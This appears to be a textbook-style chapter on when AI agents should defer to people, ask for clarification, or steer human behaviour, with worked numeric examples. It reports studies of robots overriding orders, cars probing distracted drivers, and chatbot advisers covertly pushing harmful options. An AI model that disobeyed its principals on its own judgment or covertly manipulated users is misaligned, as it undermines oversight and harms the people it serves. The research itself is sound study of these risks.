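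### Orders that look like mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the action that best fits its estimate. If its model of the person is correct, the ideal version of the second robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one. If the person sometimes gives poor orders, it does better, but only because it sometimes disobeys.

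However, the model of the person will rarely be correct. Milli and colleagues simulated a person who cared about ten features of each action. Robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots whose models added irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the always-obedient robot.

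Suppose a delivery robot's model covers only time and distance, and its owner orders a longer, slower route because it is shaded. No weighting of time and distance makes that order sensible, so the robot treats it as an error and overestimates *e*. The spill that Fisac and colleagues' drone couldn't detect caused the same problem.

Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot with an adequate model would nearly always have obeyed. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this check helped robots that were missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey,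 but should "err on the side of obedience" until then.

The off-switch example supports them when the agent is unsure. If the agent wrongly defers to someone who decides no better than a coin toss, it gets 0.2 instead of 0.4, a loss of 0.2. If it wrongly overrides someone who never errs, it gets 0.4 instead of 1.2, a loss of 0.8. When the agent is 95% sure of its action, wrongly deferring is the larger mistake, losing 0.9 compared with 0.1 for wrongly overriding. But an agent with an incomplete model may be wrong to be 95% sure.

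Agents built on language models often make the opposite mistake and take an instruction too literally. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to add a payment retry feature. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so an agent that does exactly as asked will charge customers twice. Across 64 software and research tasks, prompting models to treat the instruction as evidence raised their scores by 16 to 34 points over literal obedience. Even so, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with an incomplete instruction than with a complete one.

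An agent that makes sure each customer pays once is still doing what the shop owner wanted. This is a milder departure from obedience than overriding an order, the case Milli and colleagues studied, so it needs less justification.

### Assistance games in Minecraft

Early work on assistance games used tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger world with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The person can see a plan of a house and the agent can't. Both gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point each time either gets one wrong.

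Standard reinforcement learning failed here. An agent that doesn't yet know what the house should look like gets most blocks wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. A method called AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. During training, a search uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

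An agent that defers to the person's goal still has to predict the person, because the method needs a human model to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Those that assumed near-optimal building predicted people badly and built too fast. Behaviour clones predicted people well but built too slowly. The best models combined a clone with search, and the researchers chose one whose clone was trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

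Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. They rated the AssistanceZero agent's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for an agent trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero agent than alone. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the agent removed others like them. This form of deference is useful because the person can correct a mistake without explaining the rule behind it.

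The shared reward also matters for safety. The researchers tried rewarding a standard agent only for the blocks it placed, and warned that this could teach an agent to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Sixteen people and one game are a small basis for claims about assistants in general, and there are also theoretical limits on how well an assistant can do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the person and the assistant improve their strategies over many rounds. Its efficient algorithms approach about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption about the limits of computation is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for an easier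 class of games, in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty.

### Asking before acting

The off-switch game assumes that answering questions doesn't burden the person. If the time and annoyance of a question subtract *c* points, asking in the worked example yields 1.2 − 2*e* − *c*. When the person errs 10% of the time, the agent should ask only if *c* is below 0.6.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this reasoning to language models. Their system, REVOIR, works as follows:

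1. It lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts questions, simulates the user's answer under the different readings, and estimates how well it could act after hearing each answer.
3. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer.
4. It estimates the value of acting at once, including what it would learn if the user then corrected it.
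5. It asks only if asking has the higher value.

A simpler rule is to ask whichever question reduces uncertainty most, but that can waste the user's time. For example, there is no use in asking whether someone prefers white or blue plates if the cupboard holds only white ones.

In a simulated household where an agent cooks for users with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a question-answering test, REVOIR asked less when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. That makes sense for a wrong answer, but not for a deleted file, which the user may be unable to recover. All the users were simulated, so these results don't show how well the method works with people who give careless or contradictory answers.

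The timing of an agent's question also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary detail from agents' instructions and supplied it at a chosen point during the task. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the missing detail was the goal, agents in one set of tasks solved 78% if they received it a tenth of the way through, 50% if they received it three tenths of the way through, and 40% if they never received it. When the missing detail was which data to use, supplying it helped until about halfway through. Supplying it near the end was worse than never supplying it (25% of tasks solved, against 33%).

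When the late-2025 models in that study could choose whether and when to ask, they asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Simply telling models to ask doesn't reliably fix this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Results were also uneven on *Ambig-DS* (2026), a set of data-analysis tasks. Under instructions to ask sparingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for clarification on 94% of the tasks that didn't make clear what to predict and on none of the fully specified ones. But when the scoring method was unclear, GPT-5.4 never asked. More reasoning isn't a reliable fix either, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues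 found that reasoning models generally asked less as they reasoned more.

Agents do somewhat better in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may still ask at the wrong moments. Experienced users were more likely than new users to let the agent work without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to prefer correcting the agent to answering its requests for permission.

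The newest models can learn a good deal by asking. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agents question a simulated client, then build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted and delivered fully working software in 67% of tasks. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because one failed test fails the whole task while a partly correct answer earns half marks. The simulated client also answered from a complete list of requirements. Liu and colleagues found that many real users don't have one. In 100 recorded coding sessions, 56% of the opening instructions left out something the job turned out to need. Asking can't recover what the user doesn't know, though the agent may find it in the project itself.

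### Whose decision it is

In all these arguments, the person is a source of information, and the agent should defer to them only while their judgement is better than its own. Defenders of deference can reply that a person's authority over their own affairs doesn't depend on being predictable, or even on being right. If someone tells a household robot to throw out their old letters, the robot isn't entitled to keep them, because they belong to that person. This holds even if the robot didn't predict the order and calculates that the person will probably regret it.

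The worked example can include this by subtracting a penalty, *k*, when the agent overrides the person. Acting then yields 0.4 − *k*, and deferring is better while *e* is below 0.4 + *k*/2. With *k* = 0.5, the agent would defer even to someone who was wrong 60% of the time. But a large enough benefit would still outweigh any fixed *k*. Someone who regards authority as a right would object to weighing it against benefits, and would instead remove overriding from the agent's options before the agent compares the rest.

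The two views imply different actions when a competent adult is a worse judge of their own interests than the agent. An adult who keeps choosing a slow route home is a better test of this than the toddler in the car, who lacks both good judgement and the authority to direct it. If deference rests on accuracy, the car should overrule the adult once it predicts well enough which route they will be glad to have taken, so the case for deferring weakens as agents improve. If deference rests on authority, the car should take the slow route however good its predictions are.

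The argument from authority seems right for matters like these, but it doesn't extend to decisions that put other people at risk. A passenger can choose the destination but can't authorise the car to speed past a school. The argument also doesn't settle what the agent should do when the person hasn't decided anything, or when two people with equal authority disagree.

A person's authority also doesn't extend to slips. Someone who presses the wrong button, or says "letters" when they mean "leaflets", hasn't decided to throw their letters away. So a surprising order is a good reason to check, especially when the result would be hard to undo. The robot can ask whether the person really means the letters, and throw them out if the answer is yes.

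## Steering people's responses, and where that becomes exploitation

An agent that defers to people still changes what they do. A robot that stops in a doorway makes everyone else walk around it, and a question interrupts the person asked. In the 2019 kitchen study, people learned to get out of the way of self-play agents that nobody had trained to influence them. If an agent influences people whatever it does, it could at least predict those effects and plan with them in mind.

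Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues make this case for driverless cars in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). They argue that a car that only predicts where others will go and keeps clear of them drives defensively and is hard for others to read. In heavy traffic, it might wait a long time for a gap, even though a driver in the next lane would slow down if the car started to move over.

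### Planning through the person's response

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives the method in full. In principle, the car and the driver are playing a game in which each reasons about the other. Solving that game takes too long, and people rarely behave as its solution predicts. Sadigh therefore assumes that the driver can tell what the car will do over the next moment and simply makes the best of it. If *r* is the car's planned movement and *h* is the driver's, the driver's response is

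*h*(*r*) = argmax over *h* of *R*_H(*r*, *h*)

*R*_H is the driver's reward for things like keeping up speed and avoiding collisions. The researchers estimated it from recordings of people driving in a simulator. The car then chooses the *r* that maximises its own reward, *R*_R(*r*, *h*(*r*)), carries out its first step and plans again.

To improve a plan, the program works out how a small change in *r* would affect the car's reward:

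∂*R*_R/∂*r* + ∂*R*_R/∂*h* · d*h*/d*r*

The first term is the direct effect of the change, and the second is the effect through the driver's response. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle leaves out the second term.

Suppose a self-driving car loses 1 point for the effort of merging ahead of a driver, or 4 points for the delay of waiting to merge behind. If the car merges ahead, the driver can brake and lose 2 points, or keep going and crash, in which case each of them loses 100. The driver's best response is to brake, so the car merges ahead. A planner that expects the driver to keep going regardless would wait.

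Sadigh and colleagues' car found several manoeuvres this way, though nobody had programmed them as signals. It merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first.

Ten people then drove alongside the car in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car was rewarded only for its own speed and safety. In the other conditions, it was also rewarded for a particular effect on the driver. Drivers slowed down when the car was rewarded for that (p < .0001), moved left or right as intended (p < .001 or lower), and crossed the junction first more often (p < .0001). Their speeds didn't fully match those of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

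The study shows that a car can steer drivers, but not that steering them improves traffic. In the first test, the car was rewarded for slowing a driver down, which did not benefit the driver. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a car using the method is more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles. An overview of this research, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". But the tests with people involved one driver at a time, and Sadigh accepts that the model would fail with someone trying to thwart the car.

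### Testing whether a driver is paying attention

A driver who is looking at a phone won't brake. If the probability of this is *d*, the car's average penalty for merging ahead in the example is (1 − *d*) · 1 + *d* · 100 points. This is lower than the 4-point penalty for waiting only if *d* is below about 3%. The car can rarely be that sure a driver is paying attention from watching them drive in a straight line, but it could edge towards their lane and see whether they react.

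Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, call this active information gathering. The car holds a belief *b* in each type of driver, such as attentive or distracted, and updates it as the driver responds. Its uncertainty is the *entropy* of those beliefs:

*H*(*b*) = −(sum over types of *b* · log *b*)

With two driver types, the entropy of the car's belief is 0.69 nats when the belief is split 50–50 and 0.33 when it is split 90–10. The car earns reward for reducing this entropy, so it favours manoeuvres to which attentive and distracted drivers would respond differently. Its ordinary reward still counts, which discourages it from causing a crash to learn about the driver.

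Suppose the driver in the merging example has a 10% chance of being distracted, and edging over loses 0.5 points but always reveals whether the driver is distracted. Merging at once loses 10.9 points on average, and waiting loses 4. Edging over first loses an average of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.8 points, because the car then merges ahead of an attentive driver and waits for a distracted one.

Eight people drove in the simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or crept into a junction. It identified both attentive and distracted drivers more accurately than a car that only watched (p < .0001). When it learned that a driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply or backed out of the junction.

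Some tests can help the person being tested. In one simulation, a self-driving car slowed down and moved aside to find out whether a driver wanted to change lanes. This let the driver merge sooner, although the car was not rewarded for helping.

Braking in front of someone to see whether they are distracted is harder to defend, because it is most dangerous for the distracted drivers it is supposed to find. Sadigh reports that in these experiments the car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle, and even collided with it. Sadigh and colleagues had not tested whether people would accept being probed, and they note that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. The method also needs a model of each type of driver. The researchers modeled a distracted driver as an ordinary one who gives less weight to avoiding collisions. If a real driver slows down for some other reason,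 the car could classify them as attentive.

### Steering a partner towards a better result

The driver in these models knows what is good for them and acts on it. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) instead studies people who do worse than they could, perhaps because they lack information. In one of its kitchen games, a soup earns double if the person delivers it, so the agent should get the person to deliver it.

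The agent learned from recordings of pairs of people and never practised with a person or a simulator. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses recorded games to estimate how much reward each action eventually leads to, and can combine pieces of different games. In one recording, someone might pick up a plate by mistake and leave it on a counter. In another, someone might abandon a different job because a plate is within reach. From these, the agent can infer that leaving a plate beside a person will get them to serve the soup. The researchers confirmed that no recorded pair had used this strategy.

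Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games with each method in each kitchen. The new agent scored higher on average than both clones of human players and a fictitious co-play agent. In one game it left a plate near its partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup.

A second version also inferred the partner's current strategy from their recent moves. It played in kitchens where all-tomato soups earned double. When its partner headed for the onions, it stood in the way. It went back to its own work once they turned to the tomatoes. This version outscored agents that ignored the partner's strategy. When the researchers replaced the people with a program that always fetched onions, all the methods scored about the same, which suggests the advantage came from changing what people did. Hong and colleagues also point out that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first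 100, but this is weaker evidence because a kitchen that starts with empty pots can't produce soup straight away.

The person gains from this steering too, because the team shares the score. But the agent steers by blocking the onions. If the game had allowed messages, it could have told the person that tomato soup scores double. Telling people also lets them correct the agent, since a cook might know, for example, that the next customer is allergic to tomatoes. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the risk that an agent with the wrong objective will steer people towards worse results.

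### Criteria for manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review attempts to separate acceptable influence from manipulation. They find that definitions of manipulation draw on incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An agent has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. A developer can check for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the agent's actions to its reward that passes through the person's behaviour. Sadigh's car has such a path by design. A developer can hide the incentive from the agent by training it with a model in which its actions don't affect the person. The ordinary driverless-car planner already uses such a model, since it treats other drivers as moving obstacles. It has no incentive to influence them, but it still affects them in ways it doesn't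 account for.

An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing, and an agent with an incentive to influence people may never discover that doing so would help it meet its objective. Intent is meant to separate planned effects from accidental ones. Carroll, Chan and colleagues count an effect as intended if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This is easy to establish for a car that calculates *h*(*r*), but much harder for a language model, whose planning isn't written down anywhere. Researchers can still test whether the model changes its behaviour when a form of influence stops working.

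Influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how the agent is trying to change them. This matters because people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may not resist it. Researchers can't measure covertness just by asking people whether they noticed the influence, since the question may prompt them to say they did.

Deciding whether an action harmed someone requires a comparison. On one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, but it is often unclear what would have happened otherwise. Comparing people with how they were before is a poor substitute, because people change anyway and some changes are for the better, as when a news service informs its readers.

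In all the examples in this section, the agent plans for its effect on the person. They differ mainly in how covert and harmful the influence is. The example of the hidden sales target represents the kind of adviser described below.

| Action | Would the person see the purpose? | Is the person worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Car backs up so that a driver goes first | Probably | No |
| Car merges ahead so that a driver brakes | Probably | Slightly |
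| Car brakes to test the driver behind | Probably not | Slightly, with some risk of a crash |
| Cook leaves a plate beside a partner | Perhaps | No |
| Chatbot recommends a product because of a hidden sales target | Probably not | Yes, if the product is a bad buy |

Exploitation and manipulation overlap but are different. A car that forces its way in front of a human driver does so openly, so it doesn't deceive them. It still exploits them if it gains time at their expense by relying on their wish to avoid a crash. Steering someone secretly for their own good is manipulation on some definitions, but it isn't exploitation because the agent gains nothing at their expense.

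### Advisers with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested covert influence on 233 people. Each participant considered three imaginary decisions, either about money, such as what to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again.

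The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three agents. The first was neutral and tried to help the user. The second had instructions to secretly push a harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics, such as flattery and guilt. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Decision and change | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
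|---|---|---|---|
| Money: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for two entries in the first row, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim. Even on those figures, the hidden aim made harmful switches 26.5 percentage points more common.

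Giving the agent a list of tactics made no clear difference to these rates, but it may have made the influence easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 29% of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the agent had the list, compared with 13% when it had only a hidden aim. Most people still found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial decisions, about 87% found the agent with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent.

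Participants weren't risking real money, and people may be more careful when they are. But the researchers also screened out people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, some of whom could be easier to manipulate. The agents were instructed to manipulate, so the experiment shows how people respond to such agents but doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants behave that way.

### Charging the agent for inconvenience

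One way to limit exploitation is to make the agent pay for the trouble it causes. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that cars which plan through people's responses had begun to cut drivers off and creep into junctions to go first. They proposed that the car minimise

own cost + λ · max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in a comparison case)

The number λ sets how much weight courtesy gets. The car is penalized for making the driver worse off than in the comparison case, but gets no reward for making them better off. Sun and colleagues justify this by citing research showing that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

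In the merging example, the car loses 1 point by cutting in closely, and the driver loses 2. Suppose the car could also speed up and leave a larger gap, losing 2.5 points while the driver loses 0.5. If it waits, it loses 4 and the driver loses nothing. When the driver's loss is measured against being undisturbed, the car cuts in closely if λ is below 1, leaves the larger gap if λ is between 1 and 3, and waits if λ is above 3. Similarly, as λ rose in Sun and colleagues' simulations, the cars left more room, and with a faster driver they merged behind.

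The choice of comparison case can matter as much as λ. Sun and colleagues consider three:

- the car is not there;
- the car does whatever helps the driver most;
- the car carries on as it was.

Suppose a driver wants to turn right into the path of the car. In the first two cases, the driver could turn at once, so a courteous car slows down. In the third, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so even a very courteous car goes first, because doing so adds no inconvenience. We can't use the formula to decide who should have gone first, because the designer already decided that by choosing the comparison.

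Sun and colleagues also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They fitted models to 100 real lane changes on a Californian highway and used them to try to reproduce another 53. The model with a courtesy term produced paths closer to the real ones, which suggests that drivers weigh the inconvenience they cause. A self-driving car may still need to be more courteous than the average driver.

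The method has two weaknesses when people are hard to model. First, it requires an accurate estimate of how much each outcome matters to the driver, and a short delay would harm a driver rushing to a hospital far more than the model assumes. Second, Sun and colleagues made the car courteous to only one driver at a time. In one simulation, a very courteous car backed up to block a third car so that the driver it was courteous to could pass.

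### Limiting the loss from a wrong model

Game theorists have developed a different limit, for agents that want to exploit an opponent's habits without becoming easy to exploit themselves. Michael Johanson and colleagues introduced the *restricted Nash response* for poker programs in 2007. It applies to two-player zero-sum games. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the agent most. It picks the strategy *s* that maximises

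*p* · *u*(*s*, model) + (1 − *p*) · min over *h* of *u*(*s*, *h*)

Here *u* is the agent's average winnings and *h* is any strategy the opponent could use. When *p* = 1, the agent fully trusts its model and plays the best response to it. When *p* = 0, it ignores the model and plays an equilibrium strategy, which guards against every opponent.

Rock-paper-scissors shows what happens in between. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. Suppose the agent predicts that a person will play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

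| Trust in the model, *p* | Agent's strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Largest average loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 0.89 | Paper two thirds of the time, otherwise rock | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 0.89 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy earns two thirds of the possible gain and risks a third of the possible loss. No strategy with the same maximum loss could earn more from a person who fits the model. If the person instead anticipates the agent's moves, they can take at most a third of a point per round.

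But this kind of safety protects only the agent. A restricted Nash response still takes as much as it can, within its limit on risk, from someone who fits the model, so someone who predictably plays rock still loses. The courtesy term protects the person but does little to protect the agent from a wrong model. An agent that steers people therefore needs both limits. The game-theoretic limit is also harder to apply outside zero-sum games. On the road, the worst case is a driver who rams the car. Few drivers would do that, so planning for it brings back the excessive caution of the full worst-case monitor.

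### When the person does not fit the model

These limits suggest an argument that exploitation is self-defeating. An agent has to know how someone will respond in order to exploit them, so exploitation should be least reliable with people the agent can't model. A sensible agent would then leave those people alone, even if it cared only about its own reward.

The driving example supports this. Cutting in saves the car 3 points compared with waiting if the driver brakes, and loses it 96 if they don't. In general, if a successful attempt gains *g* and a failed one loses *l*, the attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above

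*l* / (*g* + *l*)

For the car this is 96/99, or about 97%. A planner that tracks confidence in its model would also stop relying on a driver whose behaviour no longer fitted that model.

As with caution margins, that protection can come too late. A distracted driver who holds a steady speed fits the model until they need to brake. By then the car has already cut in, and the driver also bears the consequences of the mistake.

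The argument fails when the agent loses almost nothing from a failed attempt. Suppose a sales chatbot gains 3 points when it persuades a customer to buy something useless and loses 0.1 when the customer refuses. It gains on average by trying whenever its chance of success is above about 3%. It doesn't need a good model of each customer, only a weakness that enough customers share. Sabour and colleagues found that hidden aims worked about as well without a list of psychological tactics as with one, so this may take only ordinary skill. Some customers will notice and stop using the chatbot, which increases its loss from failed attempts, but most people in that experiment didn't mention noticing anything.

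An agent might also deal with unpredictable people by making them more predictable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that systems that recommend videos or posts could have an incentive to do this, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation with a similar incentive, in which one car at a roundabout was rewarded only for certainty about the other car's next move. Certainty was measured as the gap between the probabilities of the other car's most likely and second most likely responses.

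| What the merging car aims for | Average distance between the cars | Average time to resolve the encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Its own interests | 8.74 m | 4.63 s |
| Courtesy | 10.26 m | 4.38 s |
| Certainty about the other car | 5.74 m | 5.24 s |

When the certainty-seeking car was ahead of the other car, it slowed down to block it, and when it was behind, it sped up to chase it. It came closest to the other car and took the longest. The courteous car kept the greatest distance and was the quickest, because it either cleared the way promptly or let the other car through. Both cars in the simulation were automated, and the other car had exact information about what the merging car would do, so the certainty-seeking strategy would probably be even more dangerous around a human driver.

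With people it can't model, an agent should choose forms of influence that do little harm if they fail. If a car backs up at a junction and the other driver doesn't respond, both have lost a few seconds. If a cook leaves a plate beside a partner who ignores it, someone else can pick it up. Cutting in front of a driver is safe only if the driver brakes, so the car should first have good evidence that this driver is paying attention.

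## Whether people take advantage of machines that yield

People can exploit agents as well. Someone who knows that a robot always stops can walk straight at it, and someone who knows that a negotiating agent always settles can hold out for more. If many people do this, agents will lose more by being cautious and deferential as more people learn how they behave. Developers would then have a reason to make agents less accommodating, even agents that rarely misjudge anyone.

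### Chicken at the crossing

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, uses game theory to analyse encounters between pedestrians and driverless cars, which have a similar structure. Each side would like the other to wait, but both do badly if neither waits. The table gives the pedestrian's points first and then the car's, using numbers from a version of chicken in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), whose experiments are described below.

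| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the car gives way. Stepping out earns the pedestrian 100*q* on average, and waiting earns 70*q* + 20(1 − *q*), so stepping out is better when *q* is above 0.4. But a real collision is much worse than scoring nothing. If it costs the pedestrian *L* points, stepping out is better only when

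*q* > (20 + *L*) / (50 + *L*)

With *L* = 10,000, *q* has to be above 0.997. A pedestrian would therefore wait for human drivers even if 99 in 100 of them would stop. This fits *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), which describes how, on most streets, even pedestrians with the right of way let cars go first because the driver might be distracted or drunk.

A car known always to stop has *q* = 1, which is above the threshold no matter how large *L* is. The pedestrian steps out and gets 100 points, the car gets 20, and the same thing happens at the next crossing. Millard-Ball adds the condition that the car must have enough distance to brake. The car could do better only if pedestrians believed it might not stop. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares riding in such a car to "driving down a street filled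 with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the three futures Millard-Ball considers. City centres might become walking areas, with cars kept to the edges. Governments might put up fences and fine people who step into the road. Or people might keep driving themselves because human drivers get through faster. The last requires that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless.

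The first future may not be a bad one. Pedestrians are exploiting the car only if it had some claim to go first, and the payoffs can't establish that. The same problem arose in choosing a comparison case for Sun and colleagues' courteous cars.

### A car that might not stop

If pedestrians take advantage of a car because they are certain it will yield, the car could keep a small chance of not yielding. In a model called Sequential Chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach each other in small steps, and at each step both choose to go slow or fast. In the model's solution, each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will.

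With *L* = 10,000, the car in the table would have to keep going in about 0.3% of encounters. Suppose 1% of pedestrians stepped out anyway, perhaps because they weren't looking. In a million encounters, the car would hit about 30 people on purpose, which no developer could defend. A milder penalty, such as stopping uncomfortably close to the person, would be easier to defend, but the car would have to use it more often. If the penalty were a loss of 60 points for the pedestrian, the car would have to do this in about 27% of encounters.

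Soni and Fox (2026) tested the model on a real vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving car whose passenger could cut the power at any time. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps to match its speed.

People became more likely to give way as they got closer, roughly as the model predicts. The best fit implied that they valued avoiding a conflict at only 3 seconds of their time, though avoiding a collision should be worth millions of seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were protecting their personal space, or trusted the passenger to step in. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would otherwise have been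 less aggressive. This is limited evidence that some people act more aggressively when they are sure they are safe.

The experiment can't show how much the threat achieved, because no one faced a car that always gave way. The car won 43% of the conflicts, but this figure means little because the experimenter started the car closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one the pedestrian lost, which pulls the results towards an even split. The theory may also fit real streets less well, since Kalantari (2023) found that drivers and pedestrians at crossings without signals do not behave as predicted by the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

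### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

People often cooperate less with machines than with other people, a difference researchers call the *machine penalty*. They might do this because they expect the machine not to cooperate, or because they expect it to cooperate and are willing to take advantage of it. Karpus and colleagues call the second explanation *algorithm exploitation*. They designed nine experiments, with almost 2,000 people recruited online, to distinguish the two.

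Participants played for money, at two cents a point in most of the games, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The researchers told them that the AI was being developed to reason much like people. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game. Each participant played once and predicted what the other player would do.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at once. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would rather cooperate (70 points each) than both defect (30 each). Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, give the example of two cars meeting where a broken-down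 truck has narrowed the road. If both slow down, they can pass each other. If only one slows down, the other can push through, and if neither slows down, both have to stop.

Stag Hunt served as a check because players gain nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner. A player who expects the other to cooperate can expect to earn 100 points by cooperating too, but only 50 by defecting.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
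|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

In every game, people expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, so distrust can't explain why they cooperated less with the AI. The difference in cooperation was not significant in Stag Hunt, where defecting would have put people ahead of the AI but left them worse off than cooperating. This counts against the idea that people simply want to beat machines.

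A fifth game, Reciprocity, tested how people respond to kindness. The other player had already taken a risk for the participant's benefit, even though continuing could not earn that player more than stopping. The participant could then share the money equally or take all of it. When the other player was a person, 43% shared, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Those who took everything felt much less guilty if the other player was an AI.

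The Trust result is very strong, but the result for chicken, the game most like a crossing, is not. The researchers used one-sided tests for chicken and the prisoner's dilemma (p = .025 and .028), and both differences would narrowly miss significance with two-sided tests. They later repeated the Trust and chicken games with 636 people and new descriptions of the AI. Exploitation appeared again in Trust, but more people cooperated in chicken than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute the increase partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people taking fewer risks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

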